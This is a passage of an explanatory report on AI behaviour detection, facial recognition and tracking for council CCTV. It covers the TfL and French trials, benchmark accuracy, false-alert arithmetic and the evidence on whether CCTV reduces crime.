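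Researchers also use the word "anomaly" for a method halfway between the last two. Waqas Sultani, Chen Chen and Mubarak Shah introduced it in 2018 for long surveillance videos whose labels recorded that a crime occurred, but not when. Their software splits each video into segments and scores each one. Training pushes the highest score in each crime video above the highest score in each ordinary video. Over many videos, the software learns which moments the crime videos have in common. This greatly reduces the labelling needed, but the software detects the types of crime in its training videos, not everything unusual.

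A council's description of its system may fit more than one method. North Tyneside Council has announced that its new cameras can send alerts about "unusual activity", such as large groups congregating. The software could be an anomaly detector that has learned how busy each street normally is, or it could equally use a rule that triggers an alert when a group reaches a set size, such as fifteen people. The difference matters to people who gather in public, because only the rule contains a number that a councillor could ask to change.

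### Models that answer questions in words

A newer method uses vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together and have learned to relate the two from huge numbers of captioned images. An operator, or more likely a program using the operator's settings, can give such a model two seconds of video and ask in plain English whether it shows a fight.

Jung and colleagues built their detector on InternVL3, a vision-language model that anyone can download. Before they trained it on any clips of violence, it classified 78.5% of the test clips correctly, slightly better than *Vi-SAFE*'s second model did by itself after training for the task. With extra training it reached 95.25%. To prepare the training material, they had a different model, Google's Gemini, write a sentence about each clip, like "a scene of people pushing each other". Three human reviewers then corrected the sentences,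 which took each of them about 40 hours.

Vision-language models can give control room operators a reason along with the score. An operator who reads "two men are pushing each other beside a bus stop" knows what to check. The models can also take account of context that a stick figure leaves out, such as a boxing gym's banner or a film crew. However, the reason may be wrong. These models produce a plausible sentence whether or not they have interpreted the scene correctly, and a fluent account of a fight could make an operator more inclined to believe one is happening.

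Vision-language models also make it much easier to change what the cameras look for. Adding a new type of event to a classifier requires collecting and labelling clips of it, but with a vision-language model it can be done by typing a new question. This takes a minute, and the change isn't visible in the street or in the budget.

### Who decides what is aggressive

Big Brother Watch's list of planned functions includes both falls and aggression, which are very different for a software developer. A fall is a visible event in which an upright person ends up on the ground, and a knife is a visible object. Software makes mistakes about both, and may take somebody sitting down quickly for a fall, or a phone for a blade, but people can check these mistakes. Ten people who watched the clip would nearly all agree on whether the person fell, and the operator could send someone to look.

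"Aggressive" describes what somebody means by a movement. The same shove can be an assault, a joke between brothers, or an attempt to get a child out of the way of a bicycle. People on the spot tell these apart from words, tone of voice, faces, and what they know about those involved. Public CCTV normally records no sound, and faces filmed from a pole across the road may be a few pixels wide. For example, a public space protection order, which lets a council ban particular behaviour in an area, prohibits "aggressive begging" across Hammersmith and Fulham, according to Rowe. Whether begging is aggressive depends largely on what the beggar says and how, but video without sound shows only somebody standing close to somebody else with a hand out.

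"Suspicious" is harder still, because it describes the watcher's state of mind. Without a definite event to check, a developer has no firm way to count false alerts (alerts for something that did not happen) or to show that a new version of the software produces fewer.

Other councils use the word "suspicious" loosely. Brent Council's *AI Cameras Catch Offenders Within Hours* (2026) announced cameras against fly-tipping that activate "the moment they detect suspicious movement". Software cannot detect an intention to dump rubbish, so the trigger may be little more than movement at a spot where people often dump it. In North Tyneside, one purpose of the cameras is to "track suspicious persons and activity", according to a document obtained by Liberty Investigates. That could cover anyone an operator has doubts about. Hammersmith and Fulham could mean either, if its plans include "suspicious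 behaviour" at all.

Someone still has to turn these words into something a computer can calculate, and for a classifier, that is the person who labels the clips. Jung and colleagues used two levels of labels. The upper level separated violence from non-violence, and the lower level named actions such as punching, kicking, pushing and chasing. Most people would call punching violent, but chasing is less clear, since children do it for fun. The researchers say they regard chasing between people as an aggressive act, which is a reasonable choice for their purpose but not the only possible one. Gemini drafted the labels for each clip, and three reviewers had 120 hours between them to check its work.

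With a hand-written rule, whoever sets the zone and the time limit decides what behaviour triggers an alert. This is often an installer using the supplier's defaults. An anomaly detector flags what is statistically rare rather than what is aggressive, and somebody at the supplier or the council decides that rare events deserve attention. With a vision-language model, the wording of the question determines what gets flagged, so "Are people fighting?" and "Is anyone behaving aggressively?" will produce different alerts from the same street.

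Several people have already shaped an alert by the time an operator receives it, and most of them have probably never been to Hammersmith. The operator makes the final decision on how to respond to an alert, but has no say over clips that never raised one. A council that wanted control over how behaviour is defined would have to ask its supplier for the labelling instructions, rules or questions behind the software, as well as the accuracy figures.

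### Two friends outside a station

Suppose two 17-year-olds come out of Hammersmith station on a weekday evening. One knocks the other's cap off. They grapple for six seconds, laughing and swinging at each other without landing a punch. Then they pick up the cap and walk away.

The detector draws a box around each of the two friends and around the commuters nearby. Tracking numbers the friends 14 and 15, and may well swap the numbers when they wrestle and their boxes merge. Pose estimation finds two figures close together with bent arms and fast-moving wrists. The software has made no serious mistake so far, because footage of a real fight would give much the same measurements.

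A rule that detects a wrist moving quickly towards another person's head triggers an alert almost at once. The rule doesn't take into account whether the people are laughing, and the camera might not have a clear enough view to tell.

A classifier that scores two-second pieces, starting one second apart, produces (6 − 2) / 1 + 1 = 5 scores from six seconds of video. Suppose the scores are 0.35, 0.72, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.41. With a threshold of 0.8, the software raises an alert at the end of the third piece, four seconds after the cap came off. With a threshold of 0.9, it raises none. Many systems also wait for several high scores in a row, and requiring three above 0.8 would also have prevented an alert. Either of these stricter settings would also miss some real assaults, which can be over in two seconds. Whether the model could have given the friends a lower score depends largely on its training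 clips. If the clips labelled "normal" include plenty of hugging, dancing and horseplay, the model has had a chance to learn the difference, but if they mainly show people walking past, close contact and quick arm movements are enough to produce a high score.

Whether the anomaly detector flags the friends depends more on where they are than on what they do. Most people leaving a station walk briskly in one of a few directions, so two people circling on the spot stand out. On a match day, when people all around them are singing and jostling, the same six seconds of movement might hardly stand out.

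A vision-language model has the best chance of correctly describing the scene as two young men play-fighting. It might still label the scene a fight, especially if it was asked whether anyone was fighting and the faces were too small in the image to show a smile.

If an alert goes out, the operator opens the picture a few seconds later. By then the friends are walking towards King Street, and the operator has to decide from a short replay whether to follow them, radio a patrol or do nothing. Doing nothing is the right choice here, and the alert takes up perhaps twenty seconds of the operator's attention. The council's case for behaviour detection depends on how many false alerts like this there are for every real fight the software finds.

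### How a face becomes a list of numbers

Unlike behaviour detection, the search functions compare one picture with another and do not have to interpret what anyone is doing.

Facial recognition software first finds a face, then identifies it in a separate step. North Tyneside's system can blur faces in the live pictures staff watch, which only requires locating the faces. To identify someone, the software straightens and crops the face, then uses a model to turn it into a template, a list of often several hundred numbers. No single number represents a feature such as the width of the nose or the colour of the eyes. Developers train the model on many photographs of the same people, taken in different light and at different ages, until it produces more similar lists for pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people.

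To compare two templates, a computer can multiply them number by number and add up the results. If it has first scaled every template to a standard length, the total is 1 for identical templates and lower for less similar ones. Suppose templates had only three numbers and a wanted man's was (0.6, 0.8, 0). A passer-by whose template is (0.8, 0.6, 0) scores 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. Another, with the template (0, 0.6, 0.8), scores 0 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.48. With a threshold of 0.9, the software reports the first passer-by as a match and ignores the second. The first passer-by may still be somebody else, because two people can have similar templates.

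Live facial recognition compares every passing face with every face on the watchlist. Hammersmith & Fulham Council's *Social Inclusion and Community Safety Policy and Accountability Committee Minutes* (2025) record Chief Superintendent Christina Jessah telling councillors in November 2025 that the police system saves only the images of wanted people and overwrites the others within a few seconds. She said that officers check a match by hand and then check it again.

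Retrospective facial recognition runs the same comparison on recordings. The council's cabinet report gives its purpose as tracking criminals' routes across the borough. To do this, the software has to collect every match for one face and put the matches in order of time and place.

The police assurance about overwriting cannot apply to this kind of search, because a computer can only search footage that somebody has kept. To search thousands of hours of footage in seconds, as the council promises, the software must also do most of its work as the footage arrives and store the results in an index that it can search later. At 25 frames a second, a thousand hours of footage contains 90 million frames. A small, fast model compared in *Towards Adaptive Fusion of Multimodal Deep Networks for Human Action Recognition* processes 94.7 frames a second, so it would need 11 days. That model looks for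 violence rather than faces, and a council could run many copies at once, but no ordinary control room could run enough of them to cut 11 days to a few seconds.

If the index includes faces, the system makes a template of everyone whose face a connected camera captures clearly, before anyone has a reason to look for them. If it includes only clothing, vehicles and times, the software could use those to narrow down the footage, then make face templates only from the few minutes that remain. The second arrangement would keep far less sensitive information about residents. The council has not said publicly which it has chosen.

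### Following someone whose face is hidden

For much of any walk through the borough, a person's face will be too far away, turned from the camera or under a hood, so systems that follow people between cameras rely heavily on the rest of a person's appearance. Motorola Solutions offers searches for a particular item of coloured clothing across footage from several cameras. North Tyneside Council says that Northumbria Police will no longer need to give exact times or dates when requesting footage, because the system will be able to find it from a description of a suspect or vehicle. Neil Thurlow gave councillors an example of this type of search in 2024, for a woman in a red dress on King Street.

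The technique resembles facial recognition. A model converts a person's whole figure into a list of numbers reflecting their clothes, build and bags, and the software looks for similar lists from other cameras. It can also use the cameras' locations to rule out most candidates before it compares any clothes. Somebody who walks west out of one camera's view should appear on the next camera along the road within a minute or so, and cannot be at the other end of the borough a minute later.

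Vehicles are easier to follow than people because they keep their colour and shape, and a number plate can identify a specific car if a camera can read it. When the plate is out of view, the software has to rely on type and colour, which makes it hard to tell apart similar vehicles, such as London's many white vans.

Each time the software passes a person from one camera to the next, it may attach the track to someone else, because people take their jackets off or dress alike. On a Saturday afternoon near Stamford Bridge, several thousand people wear the same blue shirt. The errors build up with each handover. If the software is right nine times out of ten, the chance that it is still following the same person after five handovers is about 59% (0.9⁵). An operator can prevent this by checking every handover, but will find it hard to see where the track went wrong from the finished map of a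 route alone, particularly if the person at the end is dressed like the one at the beginning.

Behaviour detection and tracking can also work together. Once an alert flags one of the two friends outside the station, an operator could search for his clothes to find where he went next and where he had been that afternoon. Because the upgrade includes both functions, this would take only a few clicks.

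### What the test clips contain

Researchers compare violence detectors by testing them on the same public video datasets. Many developers also train their software on these datasets, so they strongly influence what the software flags as violence.

| Dataset | Contents | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|
| RWF-2000 | 2,000 clips of a few seconds each, from surveillance cameras | Fight or no fight, in equal numbers |
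| UCF-Crime | 1,900 long surveillance videos, many lasting several minutes | Ordinary, or one of 13 types of incident, including arson, shoplifting, road accidents and fighting |
| XD-Violence | 4,754 videos with sound, from films, sport, news and cameras of many kinds | Ordinary, or one of six types of violence, including riots, shootings and car crashes |
| SCVD | Short clips in the style of city CCTV | Normal, violence, or violence with a weapon |
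| Real-Life Violence Situations | Short clips from mixed sources | Violent or not |

None of these datasets is a fair sample of what a street camera records. RWF-2000's clips come from YouTube, where people upload CCTV footage mostly because something happened in it. XD-Violence includes scenes from feature films, in which actors fight so that an audience can follow every blow. UCF-Crime counts both explosions and shoplifting as "abnormal", so a good score on it does not show that a system can recognise aggression. Developers also adjust the categories. For the 2026 system, they left out SCVD's clips of violence with weapons so that every remaining clip was either violent or normal.

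RWF-2000 is the usual benchmark for fight detection. The scores below are the percentage of its test clips that each system classified correctly, as reported by Jung and colleagues or in *Vi-SAFE*. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Type of system | Year | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model that analyses sampled frames over time, without an object detector | Published for comparison in 2025 | 77.0% |
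| Vision-language model before any training on violence | 2025 | 78.5% |
| Colour frames with optical flow | 2021 | 87.25% |
| Stick figures, analysed over time | Published for comparison in 2025 | 87.8% |
| Object detector with a model that analyses change over time | 2025 | 88.0% |
| Video classifier that crops the picture | 2024 | 94.0% |
| Fistfight detector (MSTFDet) | 2025 | 95.20% |
| Vision-language model trained on short clips | 2025 | 95.25% |

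Between 2021 and 2025, the number of mistakes in every hundred clips fell from about thirteen to about five, which is real progress. The ranking of the two best systems means little, since the gap between them is equivalent to one clip in 2,000. The gap between the stick-figure system and the object detector also means little, since it is smaller than the variation in either system's scores from one run to the next. The stick-figure system does almost as well as one that keeps the whole picture, even though it discards everything except the movement of people's joints.

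Jung and colleagues' experiments also show how much depends on the labels. When they trained their model on the long videos of UCF-Crime, its score on RWF-2000 dropped from 78.5% to 55.75%, barely better than guessing. A likely reason is that a video of several minutes with the label "abnormal" consists mostly of people doing nothing unusual, and the model learned to associate the label with them. The researchers then cut the same videos into pieces of one or two seconds and labelled each piece separately, and the score rose to 83.25%. (Their summary gives that figure next to the name UCF-Crime, and a reader could easily take it for a score on UCF-Crime. It is the score on RWF-2000 of a model that had trained on UCF-Crime.)

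The model that scored 95.25% had trained on three datasets, including RWF-2000, which also supplied the test clips. Some of its training clips therefore had similar cameras and picture quality to the test clips, and reflected the same people's judgement of what counts as a fight. Models trained only on short clips from elsewhere scored between 82.5% and 88.75%. That range is the better guide to how a supplier's model would first perform in Hammersmith, unless the supplier had retrained it on the borough's own footage. It is still an imperfect guide, because half the clips in the test show a fight.

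## How accurate behaviour detection is outside the laboratory

A camera on an ordinary street may go for days without recording a fight, so nearly everything the software analyses there is harmless, and it has far more chances to raise a false alert than a correct one. Two public trials tested software in these conditions, at a London Underground station in 2022 and 2023 and in France around the 2024 Olympics. Neither measured how well software detects aggression, because the London team tried and gave up, and French law did not allow it.

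### A year at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground, tested video analytics at Willesden Green station in north-west London from October 2022 to the end of September 2023. The fullest account is *Smart Stations*, an internal review that TfL released with redactions. The trial was TfL's first use of AI and behaviour detection on live CCTV to send alerts to staff. TfL chose a small station with plenty of passengers and few staff, and kept the existing analogue cameras, which were about 20 years old, in their original positions. Hammersmith and Fulham similarly plans to connect existing cameras to servers, although many of its cameras are newer.

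The project team began with 77 possible uses and settled on 11 groups. The software looked for people who sat on a bench for more than ten minutes or stood over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds, which TfL knew from past suicide attempts could be a warning. It also looked for people on the track or on the floor, weapons, smoking, litter, unattended bags and fare dodging. Most types of alert went to the station's supervisors with a picture, but those for fare dodging did not. A supervisor could mark each alert as valid and needing action, valid but needing none, or invalid.

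Staff spent many days acting out these events to train and test the software. A police firearms officer carried a machete and a handgun around the station while it was closed. TfL's totals include the staged events, so some are higher than they would be in a normal year.

| Event | Alerts, including staged tests | What TfL or others found |
|---|---|---|
| Fare dodging | Over 26,000 | Flagged parents and children going through the gates together, until TfL excluded people shorter than the gate |
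| Entering a closed area | Over 7,000 | Often correctly detected train drivers doing their job |
| Standing over the yellow line | 2,194 | Staff made many more announcements asking passengers to step back |
| Sitting on a bench for over ten minutes | 1,953 | Strong sunlight cast shadows over the benches and affected some detections |
| Bikes and e-scooters | 644 | Could not tell an e-scooter from a child's scooter, so TfL switched it off |
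| Unattended items | 76 | "Promising results", according to TfL |
| Raised arms | 66 | Some false alerts |
| Weapons | 6 | No real weapon incident reported |

The system raised more than 44,000 alerts. It closed about 25,000 of them automatically and sent the other 19,000 or so to supervisors, who received an average of 55 a day.

Some of the alerts that annoyed staff most were correct. The litter detector accurately found newspapers and paper cups, but TfL turned it off because supervisors did not want those alerts. The alert for people on the floor found several passengers who had fallen and needed help, but it also picked out people sitting on the platform edge and rough sleepers at the entrances. TfL considered the alerts about rough sleepers useful because staff could monitor them and offer help.

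TfL's review does not include totals for the supervisors' three possible answers, so nobody outside TfL can calculate the precision of any alert. It also has no overall figure for missed events, although the team watched hours of recordings and found fare dodgers the software had missed. The team that ran the trial also wrote the review and hoped to extend the system to more stations, so the failures it admits are more informative than its praise.

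### Why raised arms replaced aggression

TfL's original list included "acts of aggression". The team wrote that it was "unable to successfully detect" them, partly because of the training data a model would need and partly for a reason that TfL has blacked out. The team then changed the alert to detect raised arms, which it described as common behaviour linked to aggression. The new alert also let staff who felt threatened and could not reach a radio call for help by raising both arms.

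PoliticsHome's *Test tube* called using raised arms to detect aggression "a clever workaround". It was clever as engineering, because raised arms are easy to see, so a developer can label them and a supervisor can check them in a second. But the posture is only loosely connected to aggression. People also raise their arms to wave to a friend or stretch, and PoliticsHome reported that the alert sometimes went off for innocent reasons. It would also miss someone who shoves a stranger or makes threats without raising their arms.

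Staff at Willesden Green reported no workplace violence during the trial, so the alert's 66 activations don't show how many attacks on staff it would have detected. Hammersmith and Fulham's software may similarly detect a posture or a fast arm movement and label it "aggressive behaviour".

TfL's next published project was narrower. In January 2025 ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* described a trial of software to alert a control centre to people on the tracks at Custom House, a Docklands Light Railway station in east London. TfL hoped to begin similar trials elsewhere in the second half of that year. The software only has to detect where people are, not work out what they intend.

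### What France allowed and what it measured

In May 2023 the French parliament authorised video analytics at large sporting, recreational and cultural events, as an experiment lasting until 31 March 2025. The law banned facial recognition. A government decree then listed the only eight things the software could look for:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- people or vehicles going the wrong way
- people or vehicles in a closed area
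- a person on the ground after a fall
- sudden crowd movements
- overcrowding
- fires

Staff of the Paris transport operator RATP said they would like fight detection, and staff of the national railway, SNCF, asked for an alert for violent acts, but neither operator could legally test this because fights were not on the list.

The law also set up a committee, the Comité d'évaluation, to evaluate the experiment. It reported its findings in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). Four bodies used the software. The Paris police, RATP and SNCF used a product from Wintics, and the city of Cannes used one from Videtics. Committee members watched the systems at work in control rooms, but most of the figures came from the users, each of which chose its own way of measuring.

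| Event | User and period | Alerts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a closed area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 79% |
| Person in a closed area | SNCF, six events | 893 | 74% |
| Overcrowding | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 88% |
| Overcrowding | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 90% |
| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 100% |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 100% |
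| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 57% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 22% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, six events | 629 | 33% |

The software did well mainly on events it could reduce to a position, a direction or a count. It did much worse when it had to recognise what something was. It mistook benches, bins, puddles and reflections for abandoned luggage, and sometimes also people who were sitting or standing still, especially homeless people. It mistook car headlights and illuminated signs for fires. Two alerts for crowd movements are too few to show whether these are an exception, and RATP had set the required speed so high that it received none at all during the Olympics.

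The table has no results for falls because the software detected them so badly. During set-up, the Paris police found that it confused a person on the ground with any object of about the same size, and they decided not to use the function. In Cannes, the software mistook the pavement for a person lying down. The committee described the performance on falls and fires as very unsatisfactory.

Hammersmith and Fulham's disclosed plans include detecting slips and falls. Falls are much easier to detect than aggression, but two products failed to detect them reliably on real streets. Wintics said the limits of its fall detection were known when it won the contract. The software is more than two years old and models have improved quickly, so a product bought in 2026 could do considerably better. The council would need results from outdoor cameras to know whether its product does.

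Hardly anyone counted missed events, because that requires a person to watch all the footage as well. The committee wanted the users' staff to stage tests, for example by leaving bags or entering closed areas, but they did not. At the committee's request, the Paris police checked one day at Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue, and found that the software had detected both patrols that entered its zone.

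### Correct alerts that nobody needed

A correct alert can still be useless. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects. Of these, 168 were false, and another 81 were about buckets, brooms and other cleaning equipment. The remaining 21, or 8% of the total, were worth an operator's attention. RATP judged that only 14 of its 2,085 alerts during the Olympics mattered in practice.

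Behaviour detection could have the same problem. If the software flags a shove and there was one, the supplier can count the alert as correct, even if the shove was a joke. A council that wants to know whether its alerts are worth having should count how many led an operator to do something useful, and publish that number next to the precision.

Few alerts in France led to action. The Paris police sent officers once because of the software, and SNCF sent staff seven times, including three times in tests before the Games. The committee said the Olympic sites were full of police officers, who would have noticed most problems without the software. It found the software most useful where few people were around, such as on a large uninhabited island near the rowing course, and concluded that the operational benefit was limited but real. RATP halved its response time to alerts. Hammersmith and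 Fulham is not so heavily policed on an ordinary evening, so alerts there could be more useful than they were in Paris.

The physical conditions are less favourable to the council. The software worked better in station corridors than in the open, and it lost much of its accuracy at night. Rain, moving branches, animals and insects also caused problems. High cameras made detection harder, although users often mount cameras high to protect them from vandals. The Paris police also recommended setting aside fixed cameras for the software, because turning or zooming a camera upset the software's settings. Council operators who move a camera to follow an incident would face the same problem, at least with any rule that depends on a zone drawn on the screen.

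### Guns, knives and things that look like them

Only Cannes tested gun detection in the French experiment. Wintics had decided not to offer it, saying its software was not good enough. That statement is more credible than most suppliers' claims about accuracy because the company gave up a selling point.

During the Cannes film festival, the software raised many false alerts when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose. It missed some guns that police officers were wearing, particularly those held close to the body. By the Christmas market, the city had chosen lower cameras and adjusted the settings, and the software detected the weapons of soldiers on patrol. It still confused bag straps and pushchairs with guns. Only one alert sent municipal police officers to look for a weapon, and they found a blunt samurai sword that somebody had won at a fairground stall.

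All of these tests are limited because real criminals with guns are rare. Willesden Green had six weapon alerts and no reported weapon incident, so the alerts were either staged or false. The tests show whether software can recognise a gun that an officer is holding up to the camera, with poor cameras in TfL's case, but not how often it would detect a weapon that someone is trying to hide.

Hammersmith and Fulham wants to detect knives, which are smaller than most guns and easier to conceal. A carried knife usually becomes visible only when somebody takes it out, which leaves an operator seconds to help. An alert could still be useful because it would start a response without waiting for a phone call, but it would seldom prevent the attack.

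### What France has decided since

France has continued and expanded the experiment. The evaluation committee had declined to make a recommendation either way, calling the choice political. A report for the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, then found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and gave several reasons to extend the trial.

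The first attempt to extend the experiment failed on procedure. Members of parliament had added the extension to a transport security bill, and in April 2025 the Constitutional Council ruled that it had no direct or indirect link with the original bill. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the technology, cites the ruling in a legal submission. Supporters tried again with a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. One of its rapporteurs, the members who guide a bill through committee, told colleagues in the Assemblée nationale that the Paris Games had shown that the time was too short. The upper house passed the final text on 5 February 2026, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2026), and the experiment could continue until 2027.

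A broader law on public order, known as RIPOST, followed less than six months later. The lower house adopted it on 21 July, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026). La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that it extends the experiment to 2030 and allows the software at events and around public buildings and places particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. An authorisation can last three months, and the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat continues.

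The group's summary does not mention fights being added to the list of permitted events. The French state, which has paid for the most thorough public evaluation of this technology, has therefore extended where and for how long it can use the software, but has not so far shown that the software can recognise violence. Parliament's decisions are evidence that the users like the software, but they add no evidence of its accuracy because no new measurements came with them.

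### How many false alerts 500 cameras could raise

The council has published no accuracy figures for its behaviour detection, but an example using only assumed figures shows how accurate it would need to be. Suppose that 500 cameras run day and night and the software scores one ten-second clip at a time. Each camera produces 8,640 clips a day, so the network produces 4.32 million. Suppose also that 20 real incidents happen in front of the cameras each day, and that the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in every 10,000 ordinary clips.

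The software then raises 18 correct alerts and 432 false ones. Precision is the number of correct alerts divided by the number of all alerts:

18 / (18 + 432) = 4%.

Even with an error rate of one in 10,000, 24 out of 25 alerts are wrong. Catching every incident would raise the share of correct alerts only to 4.4% (20 out of 452), because that share depends mainly on the false-alert rate.

| Ordinary clips wrongly flagged | False alerts a day | Precision |
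|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,320 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 432 | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 43 | 29% |
| About 4 in a million | 18 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 4 | 81% |

For half the alerts to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one clip in 240,000. The best model in the laboratory test gets about 5% of clips wrong. If it flagged 5% of ordinary street clips, the council would receive 216,000 false alerts a day. No supplier would set the alert threshold low enough to produce that many, but a higher threshold would miss more fights, and the laboratory score does not show how many more.

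The laboratory test cannot settle the matter because it contains only 2,000 clips in total. Software that wrongly flagged four clips in a million would probably pass it without a false alert, and so might software that was a hundred times worse. If the council ran a silent trial on ten street cameras for a month, the software would score about 2.6 million clips of ordinary footage, enough to distinguish a false alert rate of four in a million from one in 10,000. An operator would need to review only the flagged clips.

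The Willesden Green figures suggest that one in 10,000 may be too pessimistic for a narrow alert. TfL's system used images from 24 cameras. If it checked all of them for raised arms throughout the year, its 66 alerts would amount to less than one per million ten-second clips. But TfL introduced its alerts gradually and may have used this one on only some of the cameras. If it used six cameras for six months, the rate would be about seven per million. Across 500 cameras, these rates would mean between 4 and 30 alerts a day, which a control room could easily handle. However, TfL was detecting a posture instead of aggression, at one station, and did not know what the software missed.

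However, TfL supervisors received 55 alerts a day across all types. At the same rate per camera, Hammersmith and Fulham would receive around 1,150 a day, or one every 75 seconds. The number of functions the council switches on could therefore matter as much as how well any one of them works.

### Merging alerts and choosing cameras

The council could improve on these numbers without better software by merging repeated alerts for the same event. One person dancing outside a pub, for example, might set off an alert every ten seconds. If the 432 false alerts come in groups of four, merging leaves 108, and precision rises from 4% to 14%. RATP similarly set a minimum gap between alerts of the same type from the same part of a camera's picture. It cut the gap to 30 seconds because a longer one might have hidden a second, real event on a crowded platform.

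Choosing cameras by location also improves precision. If 50 of the 500 cameras covered the places where half the incidents happen, those 50 would produce 9 correct alerts and 43 false ones a day, a precision of 17%. With merging as well, precision would be about 45%. However, the software would no longer look for the other ten incidents. The calculation also assumes that ordinary clips are equally easy to classify everywhere. The places with the most fights tend to be where people drink, dance and jostle, so the true gain would probably be smaller.

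Scoring more often, by contrast, increases the number of false alerts. The systems that analyse overlapping two-second clips produce a score every second, or 43.2 million a day across 500 cameras. This would not multiply the false alerts by ten, because neighbouring scores are so alike. A supplier's error rate therefore means little unless the supplier also states how long each clip is and how often the software scores one.

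### What a false alert costs

The council's best reply is that an operator checks each alert and a wrong one takes only a few seconds to dismiss. At 20 seconds each, 432 false alerts take up 2 hours and 24 minutes a day, shared among the operators of a 24-hour control room. The operators also see 18 real incidents, one for every eight minutes spent on false alerts. They would be unlikely to find as many in that time by switching between more than 2,000 camera feeds. They would have heard about some of the 18 anyway through a phone call or police radio, so the real gain is smaller, but on these figures even a precision of 4% could be worth having.

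The trials give reason to doubt the calculation's assumption that operators give the four-hundredth alert the same attention as the first. Supervisors at Willesden Green acknowledged just over 60% of the alerts they received, and only 36% of those meant to protect vulnerable passengers. Some responded hours or even days later. TfL then set the system to acknowledge any alert automatically after an hour, which reduced the average response time but did not make staff respond faster. The share of alerts that staff acknowledged fell towards the end of the trial.

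In Cannes, the software raised 37,194 alarms during the film festival. Staff left nearly a third unanswered, and none of the 25,639 they dealt with required anyone to go to the scene. The Comité d'évaluation found that the number of pointless alerts in the early tests discouraged some staff in Cannes and Paris. Their opinion improved after the city raised the threshold and adjusted the system, which presumably caused it to miss some events.

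The psychologists James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) observed the same reaction in experiments. They found that most people respond to an alarm about as often as it is right, so if it is right a quarter of the time, they respond to about a quarter of its signals. An operator who did the same with alerts that are right 4% of the time would ignore nearly all of the 18 real incidents along with the false ones. This behaviour is called alarm fatigue, and it is reasonable for someone who has learned that the alarm is usually wrong.

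Council operators may do better than the staff in these trials. Supervisors at Willesden Green had a station to run, used the system voluntarily and often had to check it on a separate screen, while a council operator's main job is to watch cameras. At SNCF, one member of the video staff said the false alerts did not bother him because he could always see why they had happened, and five out of six wanted the trials to continue. But SNCF's staff were getting fewer than 30 alerts a day on average, not several hundred.

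Operators can also trust an alert too much. In a review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) found that people using automated aids both overlook what the aid misses and follow it when it is wrong. This happens to experts and beginners alike, and training or instructions do not reliably prevent it. According to the Comité d'évaluation, France's national human rights commission warned in 2024 that staff using video analytics might end up carrying out the system's suggestions instead of checking them.

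This and alarm fatigue can affect the same operator. Someone who dismisses most alerts at a glance may still rely on the software to find fights, and look less often at cameras that have raised no alert. The operator may also interpret an unclear picture as aggression because the word "aggression" is on the screen.

In France, the screens showed staff what type of event the software had detected but did not mark it on the picture, and users disagreed about whether they should. RATP would have liked a marker, which saves time and helps explain false alerts. SNCF preferred no marker, so that its staff would examine the whole picture and reach their own conclusion. Hammersmith and Fulham will have to make the same choice, and could test each option by mixing a few staged false alerts into a normal shift and counting how many the operators accept.

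A false alert can do serious harm if someone acts on it before learning that the operator has rejected it. In October 2025, gun-detection software at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, reported a student's empty crisp packet as a possible gun. School security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it. The principal did not know this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed officers then handcuffed and searched the 16-year-old. A council can reduce this risk by sending behaviour and weapon alerts only to the control room, and letting nobody pass one to the police or a street patrol until an operator has confirmed it.

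## Whether more and smarter cameras reduce crime

A camera can deter a crime, help someone interrupt it, or help the police solve it afterwards. To be deterred, someone thinking of breaking into a car must notice the camera or have heard about it, and decide the risk is too high. Upgrading the 500 existing cameras adds little deterrence by itself because passers-by cannot see the difference, although publicity about arrests might add some.

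For CCTV to interrupt a crime, an operator has to notice it and somebody has to arrive in time. This already happens without AI. Hammersmith & Fulham Council's *H&F helps machete robber arrest as CCTV network upgraded* describes a case in which operators spotted a man carrying a large knife near the Thames Path and directed police officers to him. Behaviour detection is meant to make such interventions more frequent.

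| Planned function | Main benefit |
|---|---|
| Behaviour detection, knife recognition, crowd alerts | Interrupting |
| Searching footage, following a suspect across cameras | Solving |
| Vehicle tracking | Solving, or interrupting if police are already looking for the car |
| Live facial recognition | Arresting people who are already wanted, which may also deter |
| Loudspeakers and spotlights | Deterring and interrupting |
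| Fall detection | None for crime, but it could bring help to someone who is hurt |

### What 76 evaluations found

*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) is the main review of the research. It pooled 76 evaluations, 34 of them from the UK. Each measured crime before and after cameras were installed, in the area with cameras and in a comparison area without them.

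The review expresses the result as a ratio. If crime falls from 100 offences to 88 where there are cameras and stays at 100 where there are none, the ratio is (100 / 88) / (100 / 100) = 1.14, which is also the average the team found. In *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015, updated 2021), the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, gives this as a 13% fall. *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) converts the same ratio to 10.1% using different assumptions. The table follows the College's summary.

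| Type of crime, place or scheme | Evaluations | Change in crime |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | Down 13% |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | Down 14% |
| Property crime | 22 | Down 14% |
| Drug crime | 6 | Down 20% |
| Violent crime | 29 | No significant effect |
| Disorder | 6 | No significant effect |
| Car parks | 8 | Down 37% |
| Residential areas | 16 | Down 12% |
| Town and city centres | 33 | No significant effect |
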